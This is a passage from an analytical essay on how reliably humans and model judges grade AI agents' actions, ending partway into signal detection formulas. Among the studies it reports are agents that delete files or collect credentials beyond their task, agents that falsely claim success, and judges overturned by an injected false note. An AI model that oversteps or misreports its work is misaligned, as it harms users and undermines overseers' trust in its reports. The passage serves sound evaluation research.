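To keep the action from shaping the criteria, Ding has a model write five weighted criteria from the task description, and the program reuses them for every run of that type of task. For booking a hotel, the criteria are search precision, form completion, recovery from errors, checking the confirmation, and avoiding redundant actions. The model then scores each step from 1 to 5 on each criterion and rates the step's relevance to that criterion from 0 to 1. Filling in a guest's name, for example, is barely relevant to search precision.

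This relevance number could solve the problem of the rejected first step, but Ding's printed formula uses it wrongly. The formula multiplies each step's score by its relevance, then divides by the weights of all the steps, including the irrelevant ones. Suppose four steps have equal weight. If one has a relevance of 1 and scores 5, and the other three have a relevance of 0, the average is 1.25, as if the agent had done badly. Dividing by the total relevance would give 5.

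Criteria for single steps must also specify whether an action has to be the best one available. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does not require this. It gives models a partly finished task and grades the next one to three actions against the task's requirements. An action that departs from the recorded path is not an error if it is feasible and respects the constraints. This drops condition 2 of the earlier definition of A*(s), so nobody has to search for a better alternative. A judge could still reject the cache deletion, because the benchmark counts a missing prerequisite as an error, and looking inside the cache first could be a prerequisite. The benchmark is stricter in tasks where a tool has just failed. It treats switching to one designated substitute as the best response and puts other workarounds in a separate category, which is close to matching again.

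Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, take the opposite position on efficiency. They use a separate model judge for each criterion, and the efficiency judge checks whether the agent reached its goal in the most efficient way. It might mark the agent down for listing a directory that it was going to delete anyway. Together, the judges found 267 of the 281 errors that people had labeled in 59 runs, while a single judge found 154. These counts cover only labeled errors, so they don't show how often the judges criticized a sound step.

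### Rules fixed before the run

Some criteria are precise enough for a program to test. In their study of overeager coding agents, Qu and colleagues write trap predicates before each run. These are yes-or-no conditions on the record of the run, such as "the agent deleted the old credentials file". If any of them is true, the agent has overstepped, however well it did the rest of its work. No model judge is involved, so the same record always gets the same verdict.

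The record includes shell commands, uses of the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files, and snapshots of the files before and after. Recording only shell commands would miss an agent that overwrites a file with its own editor. The rules can also combine conditions. In one scenario, the agent succeeds only if it deploys the software without collecting credentials.

Qu and colleagues check each scenario before using it. It must be possible to finish the task without triggering a trap, so at least one acceptable route exists even though nobody lists the others. They also write three scripts that behave cautiously, moderately and overeagerly. If T is the set of traps that a script triggers, the scenario is admitted only if

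T(cautious) ⊆ T(moderate) ⊆ T(overeager), and T(cautious) ≠ T(overeager).

In a task about tidying an unfamiliar directory, the cautious script lists the files, removes only temporary ones, and triggers no traps. The moderate script also deletes an old database file and triggers one trap. The overeager script deletes two folders and triggers both traps. A scenario can't be used to assess an agent if caution makes no difference to the result.

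Fixed rules produce errors of their own. When people checked a sample of verdicts, all the false alarms came from one type of scenario, in which a badly written rule could be true because the final snapshot was empty. The rules also miss effects outside the record, such as a change to a remote service.

Unlike a rule that protects particular files, a rule about how the agent works doesn't require its author to know which files matter. For example, the criterion "The agent deleted a directory that it had not listed" is true of the cache deletion whatever the directory held, and a program can check it from the trajectory. But the rule would also flag an agent for removing a temporary folder it had just created, unless its author had anticipated that case.

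## How far human graders agree, and what knowing the result does to them

Human verdicts are the gold labels for testing every other grader, even a rule that a program checks. Mistakes in these labels therefore distort the measured false acceptance and false rejection rates.

### Two graders, one run

Rosset and colleagues had at least two outside annotators grade each of 106 web-agent runs. The annotators practised on ten runs with known answers, then graded in two stages. In the first, blind stage, they saw the task, the trajectory and an unscored rubric, and judged both the outcome and the process. In the second, they saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and its reasons, and said whether they agreed.

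In the blind stage, pairs of annotators agreed on the outcome of 79.6% of runs (kappa 0.57) and on the process of 72.8% (kappa 0.45). When the researchers instead counted a rubric score of 0.8 or more as a pass, kappa was only 0.36. Two people's scores for the same run differed by 0.21 on average, so people with fairly similar opinions could reach opposite verdicts, for example by scoring a run 0.7 and 0.9. Whether a single action was acceptable is closer to a process question, so the lower figures are the relevant ones here.

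Human graders sometimes agree more than this. Rosset and colleagues cite a kappa of about 0.70 on WebVoyager's tasks and 89.3% agreement among AgentRewardBench's annotators. But an expert rejected 8 of 30 of AgentRewardBench's successes, which suggests that graders can agree and still be wrong.

After the annotators read the verifier's reasons, their agreement on outcomes rose to 82.5%, but kappa fell to 0.53. They now called fewer runs successful, and when most verdicts are failures, two graders agree more often by chance. The formula for kappa implies that chance agreement rose from 0.53 to 0.63, which more than cancelled the gain in raw agreement.

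### Correction or deference

The annotators changed 34 outcome verdicts (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator's comments suggest that at least some of these were real corrections, because they cite facts that anyone can check. In one run, an agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The annotator initially accepted the run because the agent had set the right filters, but the verifier found a cheaper car in the same filtered list. In another run, the annotator rechecked the screenshots and found that none showed the services the agent had listed for a UPS location.

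The direction of the changes is weaker evidence, because the verifier is strict. The published rates imply that in the blind stage it rejected 18 runs that the annotators accepted and accepted only 4 that they rejected, so annotators who always deferred to it would also have moved mostly towards failure. The disagreements that remained after the second stage are more informative. The annotators still accepted 6 runs that the verifier rejected and still rejected 4 that it accepted, and pure deference would have reduced both numbers. But the numbers are small, and a specific fault can persuade people even when it is trivial or mistaken.

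A better test would show some annotators a deliberately wrong verdict with plausible reasons, and ask others to recheck their work without seeing a verdict. Rosset and colleagues did neither, so an unknown share of the changes may come from deference or from rechecking alone.

This affects their claim that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. On outcomes, the verifier's blind kappa was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between annotators. The claim holds up better on process, where the verifier's blind kappa was 0.43.

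### Thirty physicians and 319 cases

Medicine has a longer record of experts judging single decisions without a list of alternatives. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, explain that explicit criteria would be ideal, but patients, treatments and results combine in too many ways for anyone to write such criteria. Hospitals rely on reviewers' opinions instead.

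Forster and colleagues gave 30 physicians the same 319 reports about patients who had fared badly after leaving hospital. Each physician rated, from 1 to 6, how likely it was that medical care had caused the problem, and a rating of 4 or more counted as an adverse event. A grader of actions faces a slightly different question, because care can cause harm without being unacceptable. One physician found adverse events in 7% of the cases and another in 68%. The median kappa between pairs was 0.26, and the worst pair agreed slightly less than chance would predict. All 30 agreed on only seven cases, none of which they rated an adverse event. Neither years of practice nor earlier reviewing experience explained the differences.

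The researchers had no gold labels, so they used latent class analysis, which estimates the truth and each reviewer's error rates from the pattern of agreement. If an adverse event is treated as an unacceptable action, the average physician had a false acceptance rate of 36% and a false rejection rate of 17%. Individual physicians' false acceptance rates ranged from 7% to 94%.

These averages show how many reviewers a reliable label needs. The model puts the share of true adverse events at 47.6%. If *k* of *n* reviewers reject a case, Bayes' rule gives

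odds that it is unacceptable = (0.476 / 0.524) × (0.64 / 0.17)^k × (0.36 / 0.83)^(n − k).

| Reviewers who reject | Probability that the case is unacceptable |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 77% |
| 2 of 2 | 93% |
| 2 of 3 | 85% |
| 3 of 3 | 98% |
| 0 of 3 | 7% |
| 0 of 4 | 3% |

Three reviewers must all reject a case for one to be 95% sure that it is unacceptable. Being equally sure that a case is acceptable takes four who all accept it, because these physicians missed adverse events more often than they reported ones that had not happened. In the first row, 23% of the cases that one average physician rejects are actually acceptable. A perfect grader would accept those cases, so its false acceptance rate measured against that physician's labels would be 23%.

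The numbers depend on how common bad actions are. If only 10% were unacceptable, one acceptance would be enough for 95% confidence that an action was fine, but confidence in a rejection would take four reviewers. The calculation also assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. Reviewers who share a bias can agree and still be wrong, and latent class analysis would then classify their shared mistake as correct. All 30 physicians may have shared a bias, because each knew that the patient had fared badly.

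### How a known result changes the verdict

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. In the classic demonstration, a 1988 experiment by psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, 20 students rated medical decisions that were identical except for the result and who made them. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version.

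Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition who could expect to live to 65. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Taking these figures at face value, the operation gives him 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years on average, compared with 10 without it. Participants rated the decision to operate from −3 to 3. When the physician had made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed. When the patient had made it, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90.

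A bad result weakened people's approval without reversing it. Most participants thought that results should count, so their ratings were consistent with their own standard. But the effect also appeared among those who said that results should not count, at 0.64 standard deviations, although the confidence interval runs from 0.21 to 1.08.

Experts also rate decisions in their own field higher when the result is good. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, ran an experiment in June 2023 with 62 supervisors of Dutch doctors in training. In one case, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The antibiotics work in one version of the case, while in the other the patient has a clot and gets worse. Across six such cases, graded out of 10 with a Dutch pass mark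 of 6, the supervisors gave the same decisions an average of 6.26 after a good result and 5.25 after a bad one.

The trainee's mistake, which resembles the agent's failure to look inside the cache, was equally serious in both versions. The supervisors' written comments would not have exposed the bias, because about 97% of them concerned the trainee's reasoning and hardly any mentioned the result. When the supervisors scored the cases again after writing the comments, the scores stayed about the same.

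Neither experiment included people who didn't know the result, so neither can show whether good results make graders too lenient or bad ones make them too harsh. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) did include such a group in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*. They asked 191 Dutch physicians, mostly in emergency care, to judge four cases. The table shows how many rated the care as adequate in the three cases where the result made a difference.

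| Case and quality of care set by the researchers | Bad result | No result given | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good care | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Injury, below-average care | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain, poor care | 5% | 8% | 24% |

Physicians judged good care much more harshly after a bad result and poor care more leniently after a good one. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, since approval can't fall far from 8% or rise far from 84%. The result made no difference in the fourth case, where the physicians in the story had handled a headache excellently.

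Plaum and colleagues also asked physicians how likely a bad result had been. For the abdominal case, those who didn't know the result estimated 14.9%, and those who knew it was bad estimated 32.4%. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to find an event more predictable after it has happened. In the server example, the same shift would change the verdict. Against a baseline of doing nothing, the cache deletion passes only if the risk of losing the build is below 20%, so a grader would accept it at 14.9% and reject it at 32.4%.

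The effect isn't always so large. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, gave 212 people investigation reports about hospital accidents and varied only the harm to the patient. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the staff's responsibility at an average of 2.99 after little or no harm and 3.25 after a death. Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise in patient safety weakens the bias, but the share recommending a punitive measure rose about as much among experts as among the public. It was 15% of experts after little or no harm and 24% after a death, compared with 25% and 34% of the public. The study had only 41 experts, however, so the rise among them amounts to four people.

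All of these people were judging human decisions, and people may judge machines differently. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, a 2021 study, participants blamed an artificial agent less when it caused harm than when it took the same risk and got lucky. The researchers call this the inverse outcome effect and have only a tentative explanation for it, but it is a reason not to assume that graders of agents are always harsher after a loss.

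### When a result is fair evidence

It can be reasonable to change a verdict after learning the result. A surgeon who has examined the patient may know things that a reviewer can't read in the file, and a good result is then some evidence that the surgeon knew what they were doing. This may partly explain why the failed bypass lowered the rating by 1.36 points when the physician had decided, but by only 0.86 when the patient had. Participants may have suspected that the physician overlooked something the description left out. (They may also just hold physicians to a higher standard.)

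Suppose the server's log has a gap, and the agent may have listed the cache during it. An agent that looked would have deleted the directory only if that was safe, so if the build was lost, the grader can conclude that the agent didn't look. An intact build is again only weak evidence that the agent looked, because careless deletions usually do no harm.

If a physician's earlier experience counts as *n* similar cases with a bad-result rate of 14.9%, one more bad result should raise the estimated risk to (0.149*n* + 1) / (*n* + 1). This equals 32.4% only if *n* is about 4. The physicians had 13.7 years of experience on average and had surely seen more than four patients with abdominal pain. Physicians who knew the result was good should have estimated a risk below 14.9%, but their average was 20.0%. Information missing from the description could explain some of the increase after a bad result,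 but probably not all of it.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) sets strict conditions for using results as a direct measure of decisions. For example, the decider must have the right incentives and enough information to learn the real probabilities. Someone grading an agent can do better than rely on the result, because the trajectory can contain everything the agent saw and so give the grader the same information. The reply is then much weaker, because the result adds little about what the agent knew.

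### Chance results in language models

Language models are prone to similar errors. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, cites a replication in which models showed much larger hindsight effects than people did when judging legal responsibility. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a related fault, in which a model judge grades only the final answer and ignores mistakes in the reasoning.

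Nakayashiki's own experiment tests whether a chance result affects what a model does next. Many agents write lessons from past runs and read them before new ones. In each of 256 invented tasks, an agent could use either of two tools, one clearly more reliable. In a sample task, one tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the other in 145. One more failure lowers the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%. A model read about a run in which the better tool failed by chance and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then saw the full record, the last result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

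Averaged over 11 models, the fresh session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Six of the 11 models showed a clear effect. Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no influence.

Part of the effect may be reasonable caution. It averaged 18 percentage points when the record didn't state that failures were independent, so a recent failure could mean the tool was broken. When the record ruled this out, the effect was 4 points. The instructions for writing lessons probably also contributed, because after a failure they told the model to work out why the run had failed, which assumes there was something to fix. When Nakayashiki added a note asking the model to judge the decision only on what was known beforehand,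 the rate of bad choices fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, with permission to change nothing, lowered it to 3.1%.

The experiment measures choices rather than grades, so it doesn't show how often a model judge would reject a sound action after a bad result. But people who said that results shouldn't count were still influenced by them, and a similar reminder only partly helped the models. So withholding the result will probably work better than asking a grader to ignore it.

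### Reviewers who sign their names

A grader's verdict can also depend on who will know they gave it. Taiwan's national health insurer pays physicians to review a sample of hospital and clinic claims and refuse payment for unnecessary treatment. Reviewers were anonymous until October 2016, when a pilot program began requiring those who refused payment to disclose their names to the hospital or clinic. In *Removing anonymity protection and utilization review decisions*, Wang, Chien and colleagues (2022) took 1,457 claims already judged by anonymous reviewers and asked other reviewers to judge them again under their own names. The share of claims with a deduction fell from 33.56% to 13.66%.

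Senior physicians, who stayed anonymous, then assessed the decisions on 695 of these claims. They found 4.03% of the anonymous decisions too lenient and 11.08% too harsh, compared with 12.81% and 2.59% of the signed decisions. Signing made the reviewers more lenient but hardly changed their total share of mistakes, which was 15.11% for anonymous decisions and 15.40% for signed ones.

These shares understate the change, because most claims deserved payment. If the 695 claims had the same deduction rates as the full set, and each mistake was either a wrong payment or a wrong refusal, the false acceptance rate rose from about 15% to 54% and the false rejection rate fell from 15% to 3%.

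Signing may not explain all of this. The reviewers who signed were different people, had less experience on average and came from specialties that had volunteered for the program. Under the new policy, a deduction also required a second reviewer's agreement, which could have discouraged doubtful refusals. A large effect remained when Wang and colleagues counted only the first reviewer's decision and adjusted for experience. Other specialties declined to take part, mainly because their physicians feared peer pressure, public criticism and offending senior colleagues.

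The direction of the shift probably depends on who sees the name. Taiwanese reviewers had to face the colleagues whose payments they refused, but a grader who had to explain a verdict to the owner of the lost build might become harsher instead.

### Grading before anyone knows the result

*OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for long-term personal assistants, hides results from its reviewers, two language models working in separate contexts. Each reads a chronological record of what the agent did, without seeing which model the agent used, that model's earlier scores or the labels for the final result. Reviewers may mark a judgment as uncertain. A program adds the results only after both reviews are sealed.

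Removing the label may not be enough, since the agent's messages stay in the record and can describe what happened. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, an audit from 2026, found a similar problem in medical tests for agents, where hindsight came mainly from patient descriptions written after the diagnosis was known. In the server case, a grader should therefore read the log only up to and including the delete command. An incident report would be a poor substitute, because its author already knew that the build was gone. If people request grades only after losses, a grader could infer from the request that the deletion did harm, so it should be mixed with similar deletions that did none.

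Graders should also give their verdicts before they talk to each other or see a model's opinion. This applies to model judges too, as *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) cites evidence that majority opinions can raise their scores for wrong mathematical solutions. Once the verdicts are recorded, graders can see the result and revise them, provided that they give a reason and both versions are kept. This lets them use any relevant information in the result, and comparing the two versions shows how much it changed their verdicts. Rosset and colleagues could tell that their annotators had changed 34 verdicts only because the annotators had first graded blind.

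The individual verdicts should stay on record as well, because a majority vote discards useful information. At the physicians' average error rates, an action that one of four graders rejects has a 22% chance of being unacceptable, compared with 3% for an action that all four accept. Both actions would be labeled acceptable by majority vote, so a model judge would appear equally wrong for rejecting either.

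## Why model judges accept too much

Experts can't read every agent run, so model judges do most grading at scale. A model judge usually receives the task, grading instructions, the agent's action history, and some of the agent's observations, such as screenshots. It writes a short explanation and then a verdict. Without tools, it can't get any information that this material leaves out.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of agents that use websites, phones and desktop computers. Three annotators independently labeled each of 1,019 runs as a success or failure, and two senior reviewers resolved disagreements. Each judge saw the task, the last five screenshots, and the text of all the agent's actions and stated reasoning. The judge's instructions warned that this text might wrongly claim success.

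The table shows six of the judges. Sun and colleagues report the share of successes each judge accepted and the share of failures it caught. Subtracting these from 100% gives the false rejection rate and the false acceptance rate, respectively. The hard set contains 284 of the runs, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed about.

| Judge | Accuracy | False acceptance | False rejection | Accuracy, hard set | False acceptance, hard set | False rejection, hard set |
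|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 69.7% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 12.2% | 8.2% | 67.3% | 32.3% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 19.7% | 2.5% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 7.8% | 27.0% | 63.0% | 22.7% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 31.0% | 3.2% | 39.4% | 82.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 53.7% | 0.2% | 31.1% | 98.5% | 1.2% |

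The top two judges are about as accurate as one human annotator. The three annotators were unanimous on 75% of the runs they labeled. If each annotator was right with probability p, independently of the others, all three would agree with probability p³ + (1 − p)³, which equals 0.75 when p is 0.91.

On the hard set, the best judge is right only 69.7% of the time. A program that rejected every run would score the same, because 198 of the 284 runs are failures. It would also reject all the good runs, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 rejects 30% of them. Sun and colleagues selected these runs for their difficulty, so the drop doesn't show how well judges would do on ordinary work.

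Most judges wrongly accept more often than they wrongly reject. Averaged over all 27 judges, the false acceptance rate is 23% and the false rejection rate is 7%, though the two rates are nearly equal for Claude Opus 4.8. Sun and colleagues count three wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection, and about two for the strongest judges. Their published rates imply more than four to one across all 27, so the three-to-one figure may cover fewer judges. Wrong acceptances outnumber wrong rejections partly because the set contains more failures than successes.

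In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted a run that had not reached the goal. One task required the agent to run "git status". The agent's account read as if it had finished, but the command never appeared in the terminal. Sun and colleagues say this is every judge's most common error, making up at least 48% of its mistakes. That can't be true of GPT-5.2, because its error rates imply about 119 wrong rejections and only 45 wrong acceptances.

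Judges of robots also accept too much. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of agents that act in the physical world, describes a judge that accepted 61 of 101 failed runs. On OSWorld's desktop tasks, in 88% of the cases where judges and the official test scripts disagreed, the judge accepted a run that the script failed. That figure probably exaggerates the judges' leniency, because Cui and colleagues found that roughly a fifth of the recorded failures on OSWorld-Verified were successes.

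### The agent's own account

To find out what drives the verdicts, Sun and colleagues changed one part of the judges' input at a time.

| Change | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that flip |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's actions and reasoning | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove only the reasoning | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Show a different selection of screenshots | Under 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| Repeat the same judgment with random sampling | Hardly any | 6–9% |

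Swapping screenshots therefore changes no more verdicts than rerunning the same judge. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely more on the agent's account than on the screen. This would explain why a failed run so often passes when it ends with a confident claim of success.

The experiment supports only part of this explanation. Removing the text made the judges less accurate, so the text helps them more often than it misleads them. Most of the drop came from removing the actions, which record what the agent did rather than what it thought of its work. If the agent's reasoning makes judges lenient, removing it should lower the false acceptance rate, but Sun and colleagues report only accuracy and flips for this test. The judges always had at least one screenshot, so the results don't show that they ignore the screen.

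*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) offers more direct evidence from customer-service runs in which the agent claimed to have done something, such as issuing a refund, that the database showed it hadn't. Judges rated runs with confident phrases like "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the real result.

Advani then tested how well five judges could separate these false successes from real ones under several sets of instructions. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more doubtful than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. The judges still stayed below 0.65 in versions of the test that removed the closing message or everything the agent wrote, so confident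 language can't be the whole problem.

Screenshots may matter more when they cover the whole run. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 931 phone runs. A simple judge that saw the actions and 48 screenshots spread over the run, but none of the agent's reasoning, was right 90.9% of the time. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, accuracy rose from 87.1% with three full-size screenshots to 91.2% with 16 smaller ones. Adding the agent's reasoning to the three screenshots raised accuracy by only 1.7 points, and with a Qwen model it didn't raise accuracy at all. A judge can evidently do without the agent's reasoning and lose little accuracy, which is useful if that reasoning is what misleads it.

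### Repeated verdicts and panels of judges

A flip rate of 6–9% hardly affects an average over a thousand runs, because the flips mostly cancel, but it matters much more to someone who needs a verdict on one deletion. Repeating the judgment and taking the majority reduces this randomness, but it can't correct an error the judge makes nearly every time.

In *OSReward*, a majority vote of the top three judges gained only about one point over the best single judge. The gain would be larger if judges erred independently. If three such judges were each right 89.5% of the time, their majority would be right 97% of the time.

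The gain is small because judges tend to be wrong about the same runs. When the errors of n judges have an average correlation ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth little more than two, and the best of them did better alone than the panel did.

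Hossain and colleagues point to similar training as a source of shared errors. The runs are another source, since a run whose record looks complete misleads any judge that reads it, and many of the hard runs also misled some human annotators. Choosing judges from different developers helps very little. In *OSReward*, the average kappa between two judges was 0.73 within a model family and 0.71 across families.

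Sun and colleagues also report that at least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict for 99% of the runs. This is weaker evidence of what a panel could achieve than it seems, because a pool with one judge that accepts everything and one that rejects everything would reach 100%, and nobody would know which judge to believe.

### Letting the judge inspect the environment

A judge with tools can open the files or query the database instead of relying on the agent's account. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AJ-Bench* on 516 runs from 155 tasks in web search, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they rebuilt the environment as the agent had left it and let the judge explore. Tools raised the F1 score of GPT-5-mini from 59.0 to 72.4 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. F1 combines the share of accepted runs that are good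 with the share of good runs that the judge accepts. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, so using a better model can produce a similar gain.

F1 doesn't show whether tools make a judge less lenient. On a set with equal numbers of good and bad runs, a judge that accepts everything scores 67, more than either judge scored without tools. On PowerPoint tasks, GPT-5-mini scored only 45 without tools. If half of those runs were good and the judge did no worse than chance, it accepted at most 41% of the good ones. Tools raised its score to 76, probably in large part by letting it confirm good work it had been rejecting. You et al. also find uneven gains when they compare judges of this kind on other benchmarks.

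Even a judge that collects the right evidence may not follow it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges tools, then added one false sentence to their instructions. It said that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite of the judge's earlier verdict, finding either that all requirements were met or that some were not. Adding this sentence reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 database rows had moved to their new location, as the task required, but still failed the run because of the supposed expert review.

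Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models classify how each verdict went wrong. One of the three was also among the four judges being tested. For the two Claude judges, 67% to 75% of the overturned verdicts followed the pattern of the database case, in which the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion, and then reversed it to agree with the note. Smaller judges more often invented evidence or stopped looking too soon. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced how often a note overturned its correct verdicts, from 18% to 5%. It also reduced how often a note corrected its wrong ones, from 30% to 12%.

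On four of the five datasets, a false note of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false note of success did. These judges therefore give too much weight to confident assertions, rather than simply preferring to accept. Since agents often assert that they succeeded, the same weakness could make a judge lenient in ordinary grading. This is only an inference from the experiment, and a note was about half as effective among the agent's own messages as in the instructions.

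Tools would be of limited use on the shared server, because the judge can't list a directory that no longer exists. It could search for another copy of the unreleased build, but finding one would show that the agent was lucky, not that it had checked.

### Reluctance to give low grades

Model judges are also lenient when no agent is claiming anything. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, asked GPT-5-mini to rate the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies from 1 to 5, given only each person's name and company. They told the model to give a 1 to anyone among the worst 20%, but it gave a 1 to only 0.2%, or one person out of about 500. When it rated executives five at a time, so that it could compare them, the share rose to 0.8%.

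The model's ratings of executives averaged about 3.6 out of 5. If it were avoiding extreme ratings only because it couldn't tell good executives from bad ones, it should have avoided 5 as much as 1, and the average should have been close to 3. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model has learned from human writing about leaders, which tends to be positive and rarely condemns anyone outright.

The leniency disappeared when Rilke and Sliwka had the model rate workers from an earlier experiment using the same imperfect performance data that human raters had seen. This was true whether or not the rating affected a worker's bonus, and the model was more accurate than the human raters. A judge may therefore be most lenient when its instructions are vague and it has little evidence, as when it is asked only whether deleting the cache was acceptable.

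Even when a judge has the evidence, it can fail to recognise the flaw. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that scored code for quality. The judge gave a program that would exhaust its memory under load 4 out of 5 for robustness, while an expert gave it 1. Another program silently discarded every error, and the judge praised this as defensive.

Rewriting the criteria four times didn't improve the judge. Asking for the explanation before the score raised its exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of five out of 54 code directories. A second model had produced most of those reference scores, so the gain may not reflect better agreement with experts. The judges in *OSReward* already gave their explanations first, and most were still lenient.

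### Judges that reject too much

Some models are strict by default. GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected 27% of the successful runs in *OSReward*. In tests by Rosset and colleagues, replacing o4-mini with GPT-5.2 made the older judge WebJudge stricter but lowered its agreement with people. Wang, Gu and colleagues found that, of two models judging the same phone runs, one was too cautious and the other too permissive.

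Training can also change this tendency. Sun and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B on verdicts that several strong judges agreed on, with extra practice on false successes. Its false acceptance rate fell from 40% to 14%, while its false rejection rate rose from 1% to 13%. The average of the two rates fell from about 21% to 14%, so the model became more accurate as well as stricter. The extra practice mainly made it stricter. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that changing a judge's instructions also tends to reduce one type of error while increasing the other.

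### From whole runs to a single action

These results only partly apply to single actions. The most common error in *OSReward* is accepting an unfinished task, but the agent on the server finished its task, and a check of the disk would confirm that it freed 25 GB. The doubtful part is the risk to other people's files, and few of these studies test judges on anything similar.

In a closer test, *OSReward* also had the judges rate successful runs on whether the agent had kept to what the user wanted and avoided side effects. Most judges gave the top rating almost regardless of what the agent had done. The best judge's accuracy, averaged across the rating levels, was 59%, while always giving the same rating would score 50%. This is worrying for the cache deletion, although the side effects in these runs were minor or temporary because Sun and colleagues had removed the only successful run with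 lasting harm.

A prompt can make a judge of single steps lenient. *ReCast* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the judge to check whether the latest step contains an error, to "avoid being overly critical", and to focus on errors that clearly derail the process. Deleting a cache without checking its contents derails the process only if the build turns out to be gone, so a judge that follows this prompt would probably accept the deletion.

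The judge also needs to see the action. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) describes a program that prepared single steps for judging but left out the tool calls, so 53 of the 60 steps examined looked blank. On the server, such a judge might read about the need for disk space but never see the delete command.

Showing the judge a reference action doesn't reliably help. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which covers tool calls, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed less with a programmed check when they saw the reference. A judge of single actions can also avoid errors caused by seeing later events. *Counsel* (2026) gives its judge only the information and tools that the agent had at the step being judged.

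Model judges can be tested directly on single actions. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) contains 8,509 agent actions that people labeled correct, neutral or incorrect. But those labels are about whether a step was effective, so a judge could match them and still approve a deletion that was effective but reckless.

For the cache deletion, it is safer to leave the agent's reasoning out of the log that the judge reads, because the agent might persuade the judge by claiming that a build cache can always be regenerated. A judge also tends to be lenient when asked only whether an action was acceptable, so it is better to ask something narrower, such as whether the agent listed the directory before deleting the cache.

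## Measuring leniency separately from skill

A judge that accepts 76% of an agent's deletions isn't necessarily lenient. It could be perfect, if 76% of the deletions were acceptable, or it could be accepting at random. The acceptance rate depends on how many of the actions are acceptable, how well the judge can tell them from the others, and how lenient it is, meaning how little evidence it needs to accept an action.

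Separating a judge's leniency from its skill requires gold labels. With them, one can calculate the judge's false acceptance rate (F) and the share of acceptable actions it accepts (S), which is 1 minus its false rejection rate.

### Skill and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sights and sounds, turns S and F into one number for skill and another for leniency. It assumes that each action gives the judge an impression of how acceptable it is, and that the judge accepts every action whose impression is above a threshold. It also assumes that the impressions of acceptable actions form a bell curve, and that those of unacceptable actions form another bell curve of the same width but centered lower.

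Let d' be the distance between the two centers in standard deviations, and measure the threshold c from the point halfway between them. Then

z(S) = d'/2 − c and z(F) = −d'/2 − c.

The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, 90% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its center, so z(0.90) = 1.28. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the skill, and adding them gives the threshold:

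d' = z(S) − z(F)

c = −½[z(S) + z(F)]

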